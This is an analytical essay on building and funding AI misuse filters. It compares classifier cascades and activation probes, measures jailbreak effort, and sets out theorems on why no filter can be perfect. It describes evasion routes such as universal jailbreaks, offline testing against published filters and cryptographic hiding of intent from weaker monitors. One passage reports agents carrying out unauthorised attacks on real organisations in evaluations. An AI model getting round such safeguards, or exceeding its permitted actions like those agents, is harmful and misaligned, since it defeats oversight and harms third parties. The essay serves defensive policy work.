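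Anthropic then used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to build filters that block information about chemical weapons with less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in automated tests with 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get past safeguards, these filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Running Claude with the filters took 23.7% more computing than running Claude alone and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

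Both figures are uncertain. The team measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the increase of 0.38 percentage points represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. The computing figure is an estimate based on the cost per token in a sample of real conversations and assumes that engineers run the filters efficiently.

The 3,000 hours of human testing also don't count as evidence for the filters that use less computing power, because the participants had attacked the prototype. Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four people had detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that it didn't change the filters during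 the demonstration, as it normally could in response to an attack, and that an automatic grader gave participants unusually quick feedback.

### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps. Anthropic first replaced the separate input and output filters with one exchange filter, which checks the request and then reads each new batch of the answer together with the request.

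The change increased the computation needed for filtering by 50%, because a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku had to read the answers as well as the requests. A small model had previously checked the answers.

In return, human testers found serious failures less often. A serious failure was a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 to the exchange filter, so the rate fell by more than half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries. But the difference could be due to chance. Even if the exchange filter had been no better than the older system, testers would have found two or fewer failures about one time in five.

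### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

The team next reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious items to one that uses more. A flag from the first filter only triggers a second check, so the first filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

Anthropic's cheap filter cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If *a* is the cost of the cheap filter as a fraction of the expensive one's, and *e* is the share of traffic it passes on, the cascade's cost is:

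*a* + *e* = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

The cascade costs 43% as much as running the expensive filter on everything. The cheap filter accounts for about 77% of that cost (0.33/0.43). Halving the share of traffic it passes to the expensive filter would save about 12% of the total, while halving the cheap filter's own cost would save 38%.

The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange filter. Updating the compute-heavy filter cut compute by a factor of three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The simple calculation predicts 2.3 for the cascade, so the real system presumably used some extra compute.

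A cascade misses any harmful item that its first, less compute-intensive filter doesn't flag. If the first filter flags 98% of harmful items and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first filter's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal attack tests.

The delay is also uneven. If a fast filter checks every message in 15 milliseconds and a slower one takes another 60 to check one message in ten, the average delay is 21 milliseconds, but the messages checked twice wait 75. Many of those messages will come from the same people, such as chemistry teachers.

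Testers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange filter. No participant in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Reusing the base model's own work

The cheap filter was now the main expense, so the team replaced it with a probe. As a base model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

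*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, the probe learns *w* and *b* from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs little extra computation because the base model has already calculated *x*. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

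A single odd word can produce a high score, so the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. In the finished system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a text filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the text filter. Anthropic later used a similar arrangement for Fable's cybersecurity filter.

The probe also made the combined verdict more accurate. On a collection of past attacks, its scores correlated less with the text filter's scores than two text filters' scores did with each other. Anthropic built both the probe and the text filter and trained them on the same kind of data, so using different evidence provided some statistical independence even without an outside builder.

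| System | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Serious failures per thousand test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text filters | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text filter | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system used less than one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange filter needed, and added roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

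Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. The comparison in the table is fairer, since all four figures come from real traffic to deployed or trial systems. There, the refusal rate is about a third lower than with the older filters and slightly higher than with the exchange filter or the cascade.

In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries, human testers found one serious failure in the final system and no universal jailbreak. This is the best result of the four, but a system with the cascade's failure rate would have produced one failure or none about half the time. There is strong evidence that probes greatly reduced the computation needed for filtering, but weaker evidence that they made it safer.

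### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a language model as capable as the base model could double the computing cost. They studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

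The team's best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model instructed to act as a filter, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. The weights treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. Used alone, however, the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, which is too many to refuse outright.

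Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends a request to Flash only when the score is in between. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone. Error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash. Kramár and colleagues caution that their margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking could be due to chance.

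Probes that use little compute can also fail badly on text unlike their training data. A simple probe trained on short requests missed 99% of harmful requests in very long texts, while the redesigned probe missed 3%. Training a probe on long texts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The new designs did little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter, and the tests covered only requests, not answers.

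### What independence costs

An outside supplier normally receives only text from a closed model, so it can't use a probe, which reads the model's internal activations. This is the main conflict between making filters independent and keeping their computation low. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate filter 2% of the base model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the base model's final layer to detect harm worked better than a separate filter a quarter of the base model's size. A supplier without access to the model would have to run a separate filter in full.

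Using only text raises the cost by less than the 40-fold saving suggests. Anthropic's cascade of two text filters didn't need activations, so an outside company could build something similar. The cascade cost about eight times as much as the system with probes. If the probe system adds 1% to computing costs, the cascade would add about 8%. A deployer that spends $100,000 a year running its base model would then pay $8,000 for filtering instead of $1,000. Many businesses could afford the extra $7,000, but a deployer that gains little from the filter might not pay it.

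A text filter adds a higher percentage to the computing bill for a small base model, because it has to read the same words whatever the model's size. A clinic that guards an eight-billion-parameter model with a filter of the same size could nearly double its bill. But the clinic's model is probably open-weight, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations. An outside supplier could build a probe for that model without asking the developer, so the conflict is sharpest for closed models.

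### Giving outsiders access, or paying for text

Developers could agree on a standard interface that passes activations to an outside filter, but the amount of data is a serious obstacle. A model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations produces about 188,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number and 40 tokens a second, that would be about 15 megabytes a second for every user, so the filter would almost certainly have to run on the developer's own computers. Google's probes need only one layer, which would reduce the data 46-fold, but Anthropic's probes worked less well with fewer layers.

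Even with a shared format, each new model would need a new probe, because the 300th activation in one model has no fixed relation to the 300th in another. Developers may also worry that activations would reveal how their models work.

It would be more practical for the supplier to provide the policy and labelled examples, and for the developer to run a probe trained on those examples. The supplier's staff could train the probe on the developer's computers. Sharma and colleagues note that the same labelled data can train different kinds of filter, including probes. A public grant for labels could therefore support both a probe for a closed model and a text filter for everyone else. Anthropic needed only about a quarter of its training data for its probe.

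Under this arrangement, an outside body can set the policy, but the developer still controls whether the filter runs. The developer could also quietly raise its blocking threshold to reduce customer complaints. The contract should therefore require the developer to report every change and to let an independent tester send secret test items through the live product.

The outside supplier could also provide the text filter, which is the more expensive stage of the cascade. The filter would read the 5.5% of traffic that the developer's probe passed to it and a random 1% of the rest, or about 6.4% in total. The random sample would help show what the probe was missing. The supplier could run its filter on the developer's computers to keep users' messages private.

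If developers refuse all access, a funder can pay the extra running cost of text-only filters. For 1,000 deployers like the one above, the extra $7,000 each comes to $7 million a year, more than the $5 million it cost to build the filter in the earlier example. If the funder paid whatever suppliers charged, suppliers would have little reason to make their filters cheaper. A fixed payment per million tokens, based on the cost of an efficient filter, would let suppliers keep what they save. The funder should review the rate often, since Anthropic's updated text filter cut costs threefold without using probes.

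Suppliers can recover some of the savings by reusing their own model's processing of each text. SingGuard processes the text once for all its add-on classifiers, and Help Net Security reports that the system stayed within its time limit even with tens of thousands of them. A hospital that needs five policies could then pay to process each message once instead of five times. A funder could support one open model of this kind and pay specialists to add classifiers for subjects such as Thai scams or suicide, without needing access to anyone's base model.

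## Evasion and the limits of filtering

A filter also has to withstand evasion, meaning attempts to get forbidden content past it. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have got past most published defences. A funder needs to know how much effort that takes, and whether more money could ever buy a filter that nobody can defeat.

### How much effort it takes

Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers and help developers fix the flaws they find. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its staff had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

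The effort needed for evasion had risen sharply, at least in places. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the Institute's red team, gave several comparisons.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
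| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The Institute's claim of a 40-fold improvement comes from the first row, which compares only two models. The testers broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. Davies calls expert time a rough measure. It also understates progress if the testers' methods improve, as he says they have.

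The gains came mostly from investment in defences. More capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a public competition, a model's score on a standard benchmark explained about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the effort developers put into building and testing their defences mattered far more than capability. This supports the case for a subsidy, because it suggests that spending more on defences makes them harder to evade. But the developers had also paid for safety training and for the quick repair of newly found flaws, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a filter alone would have produced.

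Attackers also made progress in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the seven hours needed in 2025, but the earlier test concerned biology instead of hacking, so we can infer little about the trend from the two figures.

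*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. A cost of $14,000 would put off a curious teenager, but an organised criminal group could easily afford it.

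### Why no filter can be perfect

Better engineering can make filters harder to evade, but for some policies every filter will make mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a technical report from Santa Clara University, sets out exactly when a perfect filter exists.

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts. The policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given text belongs to the set. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can output any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

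One direction is easy. If an algorithm can decide the policy, an engineer can use that algorithm as the filter.

The other direction of the proof starts with a perfect filter and a text that may or may not be forbidden. An algorithm can run the model on every possible combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces exactly that text. This search would be extremely slow, but the proof only requires it to finish, and it must finish because the model can output any text. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the text to the filter, whose verdict is always right. This procedure decides the policy, so if no algorithm can decide the policy, no perfect filter can exist.

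When the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, an engineer could list and correct them to get a perfect filter, which cannot exist. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many harmless texts.

A filter can always check text for a list of banned phrases, but no filter can correctly judge, for every program, whether it would delete the user's files. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If someone takes a program that deletes nothing and adds an instruction to delete the files once it finishes, the new program is harmful exactly when the original one finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any of the original programs finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Amer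 and colleagues prove similar results for bans on false statements of arithmetic and on messages that would lead an idealised reader, who carries out any instructions exactly, to do harm. They stress that the second result is not a theorem about persuading real people.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already applied the same branch of mathematics to filters that judge programs in *LLM Censorship*. They also proved that, for answers of limited length, a filter has to allow everything or block everything if two strong assumptions hold. The model must be able to express its answer in any form the user specifies, and the filter must not know which forms the user can understand. Any text could then carry a forbidden meaning for somebody.

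Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, so the first assumption may not hold. They also note that giving a model extra tools could make it hold. They advise treating filtering as a computer security problem, where nobody expects a perfect defence and organisations also control access and watch for misuse. Wybitul's proposal to verify users before answering questions about virology fits this advice.

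### What the proofs leave open

Real chatbots stop at a length limit, so they can't output every text, and the theorem about perfect filters doesn't apply to them directly. In principle, a table with the right verdict for each possible answer would be a perfect filter. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody could build the table, and nobody would know the right verdict for most of the answers in it.

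The theorem also gives no lower bound on a filter's average error. Some finite list of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A filter that stores the right verdict for every text on that list and blocks everything else lets nothing harmful through, and it blocks a harmless answer less than 0.1% of the time. If the policy is undecidable, the filter still makes infinitely many mistakes, but only on texts that hardly ever appear. The same argument works for any tolerance above zero, so the very low failure rates that Anthropic measured are compatible with the theorem. Somebody still has to supply the right verdicts, because no single algorithm can produce them for every list.

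Low average error is less reassuring when people choose their requests in order to find the mistakes. Let *α* be the share of uses that come from attackers, *σ* the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and *λ* the least harm that such an answer does. If no use has a negative cost, Amer and colleagues note that:

expected loss per use ≥ *ασλ*

Accuracy on ordinary traffic doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million uses a year and one in 10,000 comes from a scammer. If 5% of those scam attempts succeed and each success costs victims $20,000, the loss is at least $1 million a year. A filter that halved the scammers' success rate would save at least $500,000 a year, even if ordinary users noticed no difference.

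### When the filter is weaker than the model

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to examine how this gap limits filters.

One theorem on the limits of filtering relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Extra processors don't help, because each step depends on the one before. Most cryptographers think such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that there are many different harmless prompts, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that it has no access to the model's internals. Under these assumptions, there is a model that responds harmfully to certain prompts that no such filter can tell apart from harmless ones. Roughly speaking, the model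 runs long enough to solve the puzzle that hides the prompt's meaning, but the filter doesn't.

Ball and colleagues built this model on paper for their proof, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem does not show that every commercial model has the same weakness. But they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have later caused real losses, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for digital contracts, in which thieves took more than $60 million. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside filter is supposed to work for any model, so one exception rules out a general guarantee.

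A funder rarely needs a guarantee for every possible model, because it can find out which models deployers use and test the filter with those. But the theorem is a good reason to doubt a builder who says a text-only filter will protect any model without further testing.

The theorem is also a problem for efforts to make filters cheaper to run. Ball and colleagues conclude that an outside filter can't guarantee safety with far fewer resources than the model itself uses. This limit applies to cascades too, because the low-compute first stage has to flag suspicious items before the higher-compute stage can check them. The theorem doesn't cover probes, because they read the base model's activations. That doesn't prove that probes work, but it adds to the case for giving outside builders some access to a model's internals. Ball and colleagues want government auditors to have such access as well.

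They prove a second result about output filters, which applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. It concerns harm that depends on later events in the world and can't be computed from the text in a reasonable time. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so this result matters little for a filter that looks for obvious scam messages.

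The capability gap between a base model and its filter also appears in ordinary products. A base model may follow a long argument in chemistry or write fluent Khmer, while a small filter can do neither. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its monitor doesn't understand everything the system does. The gap widens whenever a deployer installs a better base model and keeps the old filter.

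A deployer can narrow the gap between the model and the filter by limiting the product to what the filter can check. For example, a clinic whose filter works in English and Polish can restrict its chatbot to those languages. The filter can also return "not checked" for text it doesn't recognise. For a general chatbot, such limits would remove much of what users pay for, so the filter has to improve with the model.

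### What a funder should ask for

No builder can meet a contract that requires a filter to "never allow help with fraud". Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate instead, for a stated use and adversary. For the Thai scam filter, the contract might set a miss rate of no more than 10% on ordinary harmful messages and a false positive rate of no more than 0.1%. It might also give three professional testers 40 hours each, without access to the filter's scores, and require that none of them finds a method that gets more than half of a secret set of requests past the filter.

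The contract could also specify different adversaries for different categories of misuse. Forty hours is a generous estimate of the time someone would spend trying to get help with a fake job advert, but a state that wanted a biological weapon could employ a team for a year.

The tolerated false positive rate deserves as much attention as the miss rate. Amer and colleagues argue against assuming that overblocking is the safe mistake, because the blocked answer may be a warning someone needed, as when a scam filter blocks questions about suspicious emails. They also want someone to have the information, time and authority to change a bad rule, none of which a person who merely approves each decision has.

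For AI agents, a funder should consider paying for controls on actions as well as filters for text. No algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether it will send money to an unapproved account, but a monitor can block the payment when the program attempts it, without analysing the reason for it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if the policy lists the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it.

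Monitoring an AI system's actions works only when the action itself is harmful. Saving a file is normally harmless, so the monitor would have to judge the file's contents to detect a scam, which brings back the original problem.

Incidents in 2026 show why controls on actions matter even without a malicious user. The UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. It also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations, and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind. A filter for forbidden requests would have had little to catch. Limiting which outside systems the agents could contact might have stopped them, if they couldn't get around the limits.

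### Publishing a filter or keeping it secret

A funder who pays for a filter has to decide whether to publish its parameters. Publishing them lets outsiders find faults that the builder missed or chose not to disclose. It also lets deployers keep users' messages private and stops a later buyer from withdrawing the filter.

The main drawback is that attackers can study the filter offline. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 would get past a filter. On a live service that closes an account after 20 flagged requests, an attacker would need about 5,000 accounts, and the operator would probably notice. With a private copy that checks a text in 50 milliseconds, the attacker could make the same number of attempts in less than an hour and a half without being seen. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger, since the attacker also needs the base model to answer and may face other safeguards.

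François and colleagues quote the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which says that security experts generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of the tools anyway. The comparison with filters is only partly convincing. Many security tools help defenders find weaknesses they can then fix, whereas a filter is itself the defence. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a secret key that users can change in seconds. A filter has no such key. Its parameters determine what it blocks, and changing them means retraining and retesting the filter.

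Whether to publish a filter depends on who causes the harm. A filter that stops chatbots from encouraging suicide mostly protects people who are not trying to defeat it, so the case for publication is strong. A filter for biological weapons faces a few determined opponents, and only a small number of companies offer models capable enough to need it. The builder could supply it to those companies under contract and let independent testers inspect it in confidence. Fraud falls in between, because most users of a bank's chatbot are customers, but professional scammers have plenty of time and money. The funder could publish a general fraud filter and let large deployers add a private one.

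Secrecy also makes government censorship harder to detect. Even when the parameters stay private, the funder should publish the filter's error rates and a general description of its policy, and have someone independent confirm that the filter enforces only that policy.

### Repairing a filter after a failure

When testers defeat a filter that runs on a developer's own computers, the developer can retrain it and replace it for every user at once. Fixing a published filter takes more people. The person who found the flaw has to report it privately, as the Institute's testers do with OpenAI and Anthropic. The builder then writes new harmful examples that show the flaw, and similar harmless ones so that the repair doesn't cause many more false alarms. Once the builder has retrained the filter, the certifier repeats its tests and the builder publishes the new version. Every deployer then has to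 install it, and any that modified the old version has to redo its changes.

If 1,000 deployers use the filter, perhaps 700 will install the new version within a week and another 200 within three months. The other 100 may never install it. The builder can have the software warn operators when it is out of date, but can't recall old copies or force operators to update. Attackers also learn from the update announcement that the old version has a flaw.

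A grant that ends when the filter is released leaves nobody responsible for any of this. Besides paying an annual maintenance fee, as in the Thai contract, the funder should name the organisation that must retrain the filter. The funder should also pay for a list of contacts at deployers, which costs very little. Small deployers could get a hosted version that updates itself, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

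Some repairs may be quicker if the filter uses a written policy, because the builder can send out a few revised sentences instead of new parameters. The builder would still have to test whether the filter follows them.

### One shared filter or many different ones

If every deployer uses the same subsidised filter, anyone who defeats it can reach all of them. A funder might therefore prefer to pay for several. Suppose there are ten deployers, and each filter has a 10% chance that someone will defeat it during the year. A shared filter exposes all ten deployers with probability 10%. If each deployer has its own filter, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one is exposed is:

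1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

| | One shared filter | Ten independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one deployer is exposed | 10% | 65% |
| Average number of deployers exposed | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten are exposed | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Average harm, if harm is the square of the number exposed | 10 | 1.9 |

Which arrangement is safer depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one answer from one deployer, so a diversity of filters makes success more than six times as likely. For this kind of harm, the funder should want every deployer to use the best filter available.

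If harm is proportional to the number of deployers exposed, the two arrangements do equally badly on average. Diversity still makes the outcome more predictable, since it almost never exposes everyone at once. Diversity has a clear advantage when harm grows faster than the number exposed. For example, if scammers misuse one bank's chatbot, the police and the other banks can help its customers, but they might not cope if scammers misused ten banks' chatbots at once. The last row of the table represents this by squaring the number exposed.

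These calculations assume that the filters fail independently, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone finds a method that defeats all ten filters, and that separate failures bring each filter's total risk to 10%. The chance that at least one deployer is exposed falls only to about 45%, while the chance that all ten are exposed rises to 5%. An attacker who needs an answer from only one system keeps most of the advantage, and the funder loses much of the protection against all ten filters failing together.

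Paying for ten filters also means spending less on each. If a tenth of the budget buys a filter that has a 20% chance of being defeated, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten fails. This is a serious concern because the Institute found that resistance depends on investment.

A funder can get more from diversity by putting two different filters on every product instead of giving different deployers different filters. If the filters fail independently, the chance that someone defeats both is 1%. This arrangement is better for the weapons case and for the banks, even though it costs more to run and raises more false alarms.

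The hundredfold range that FAR.AI found also bears on who should receive a subsidy. If one company's model costs $14,000 to break and another's costs $100, an attacker who could use either will choose the second, and spending more to protect the first won't stop them. A subsidy would do more good at the deployer with the weakest defenses among those whose models are capable enough to be dangerous, if that deployer is willing to use it.

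### People who run a model alone

Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out a subsidised filter. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can also cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

How much risk this leaves depends partly on what people do after a filter stops them. Let *s* be the share of misuse that goes through filtered products, *c* the share of that misuse that the filters stop, and *m* the share of stopped users who go on to do equal harm with an unfiltered model. Then:

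share of risk remaining = 1 − *sc*(1 − *m*)

Nobody has measured these quantities. For illustration, let 70% of misuse go through filtered products and let the filters stop 90% of it.

| Stopped users who succeed with an unfiltered model | Share of the original risk remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 69% |
| All | 100% |

The value of *m* will be low while open-weight models are much less capable than closed ones, and rise as they catch up. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A filter on a new closed model may therefore keep a dangerous hacking skill out of general reach for only about half a year.

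That delay can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it easily. Software companies could spend those months using the same closed model to find and fix flaws in their products. Each closed model with a new skill starts another buffer, so the benefit recurs as long as closed models stay ahead. The benefit is smaller for threats that take years to prepare for, such as a new disease.

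Developers have to provide most of the protection for open-weight models before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this was effective in models that work with proteins and had little effect on their other abilities, though further training could sometimes undo it. A subsidy for input and output filters does not pay for this work.

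Much of the harm that filters prevent involves no attacker. When a clinic's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a painkiller, the patient isn't trying to evade a filter, and would have no reason to download another model if the answer were safe. For this kind of harm, *m* is close to zero, so the existence of unfiltered models does little to weaken the case for a subsidy.
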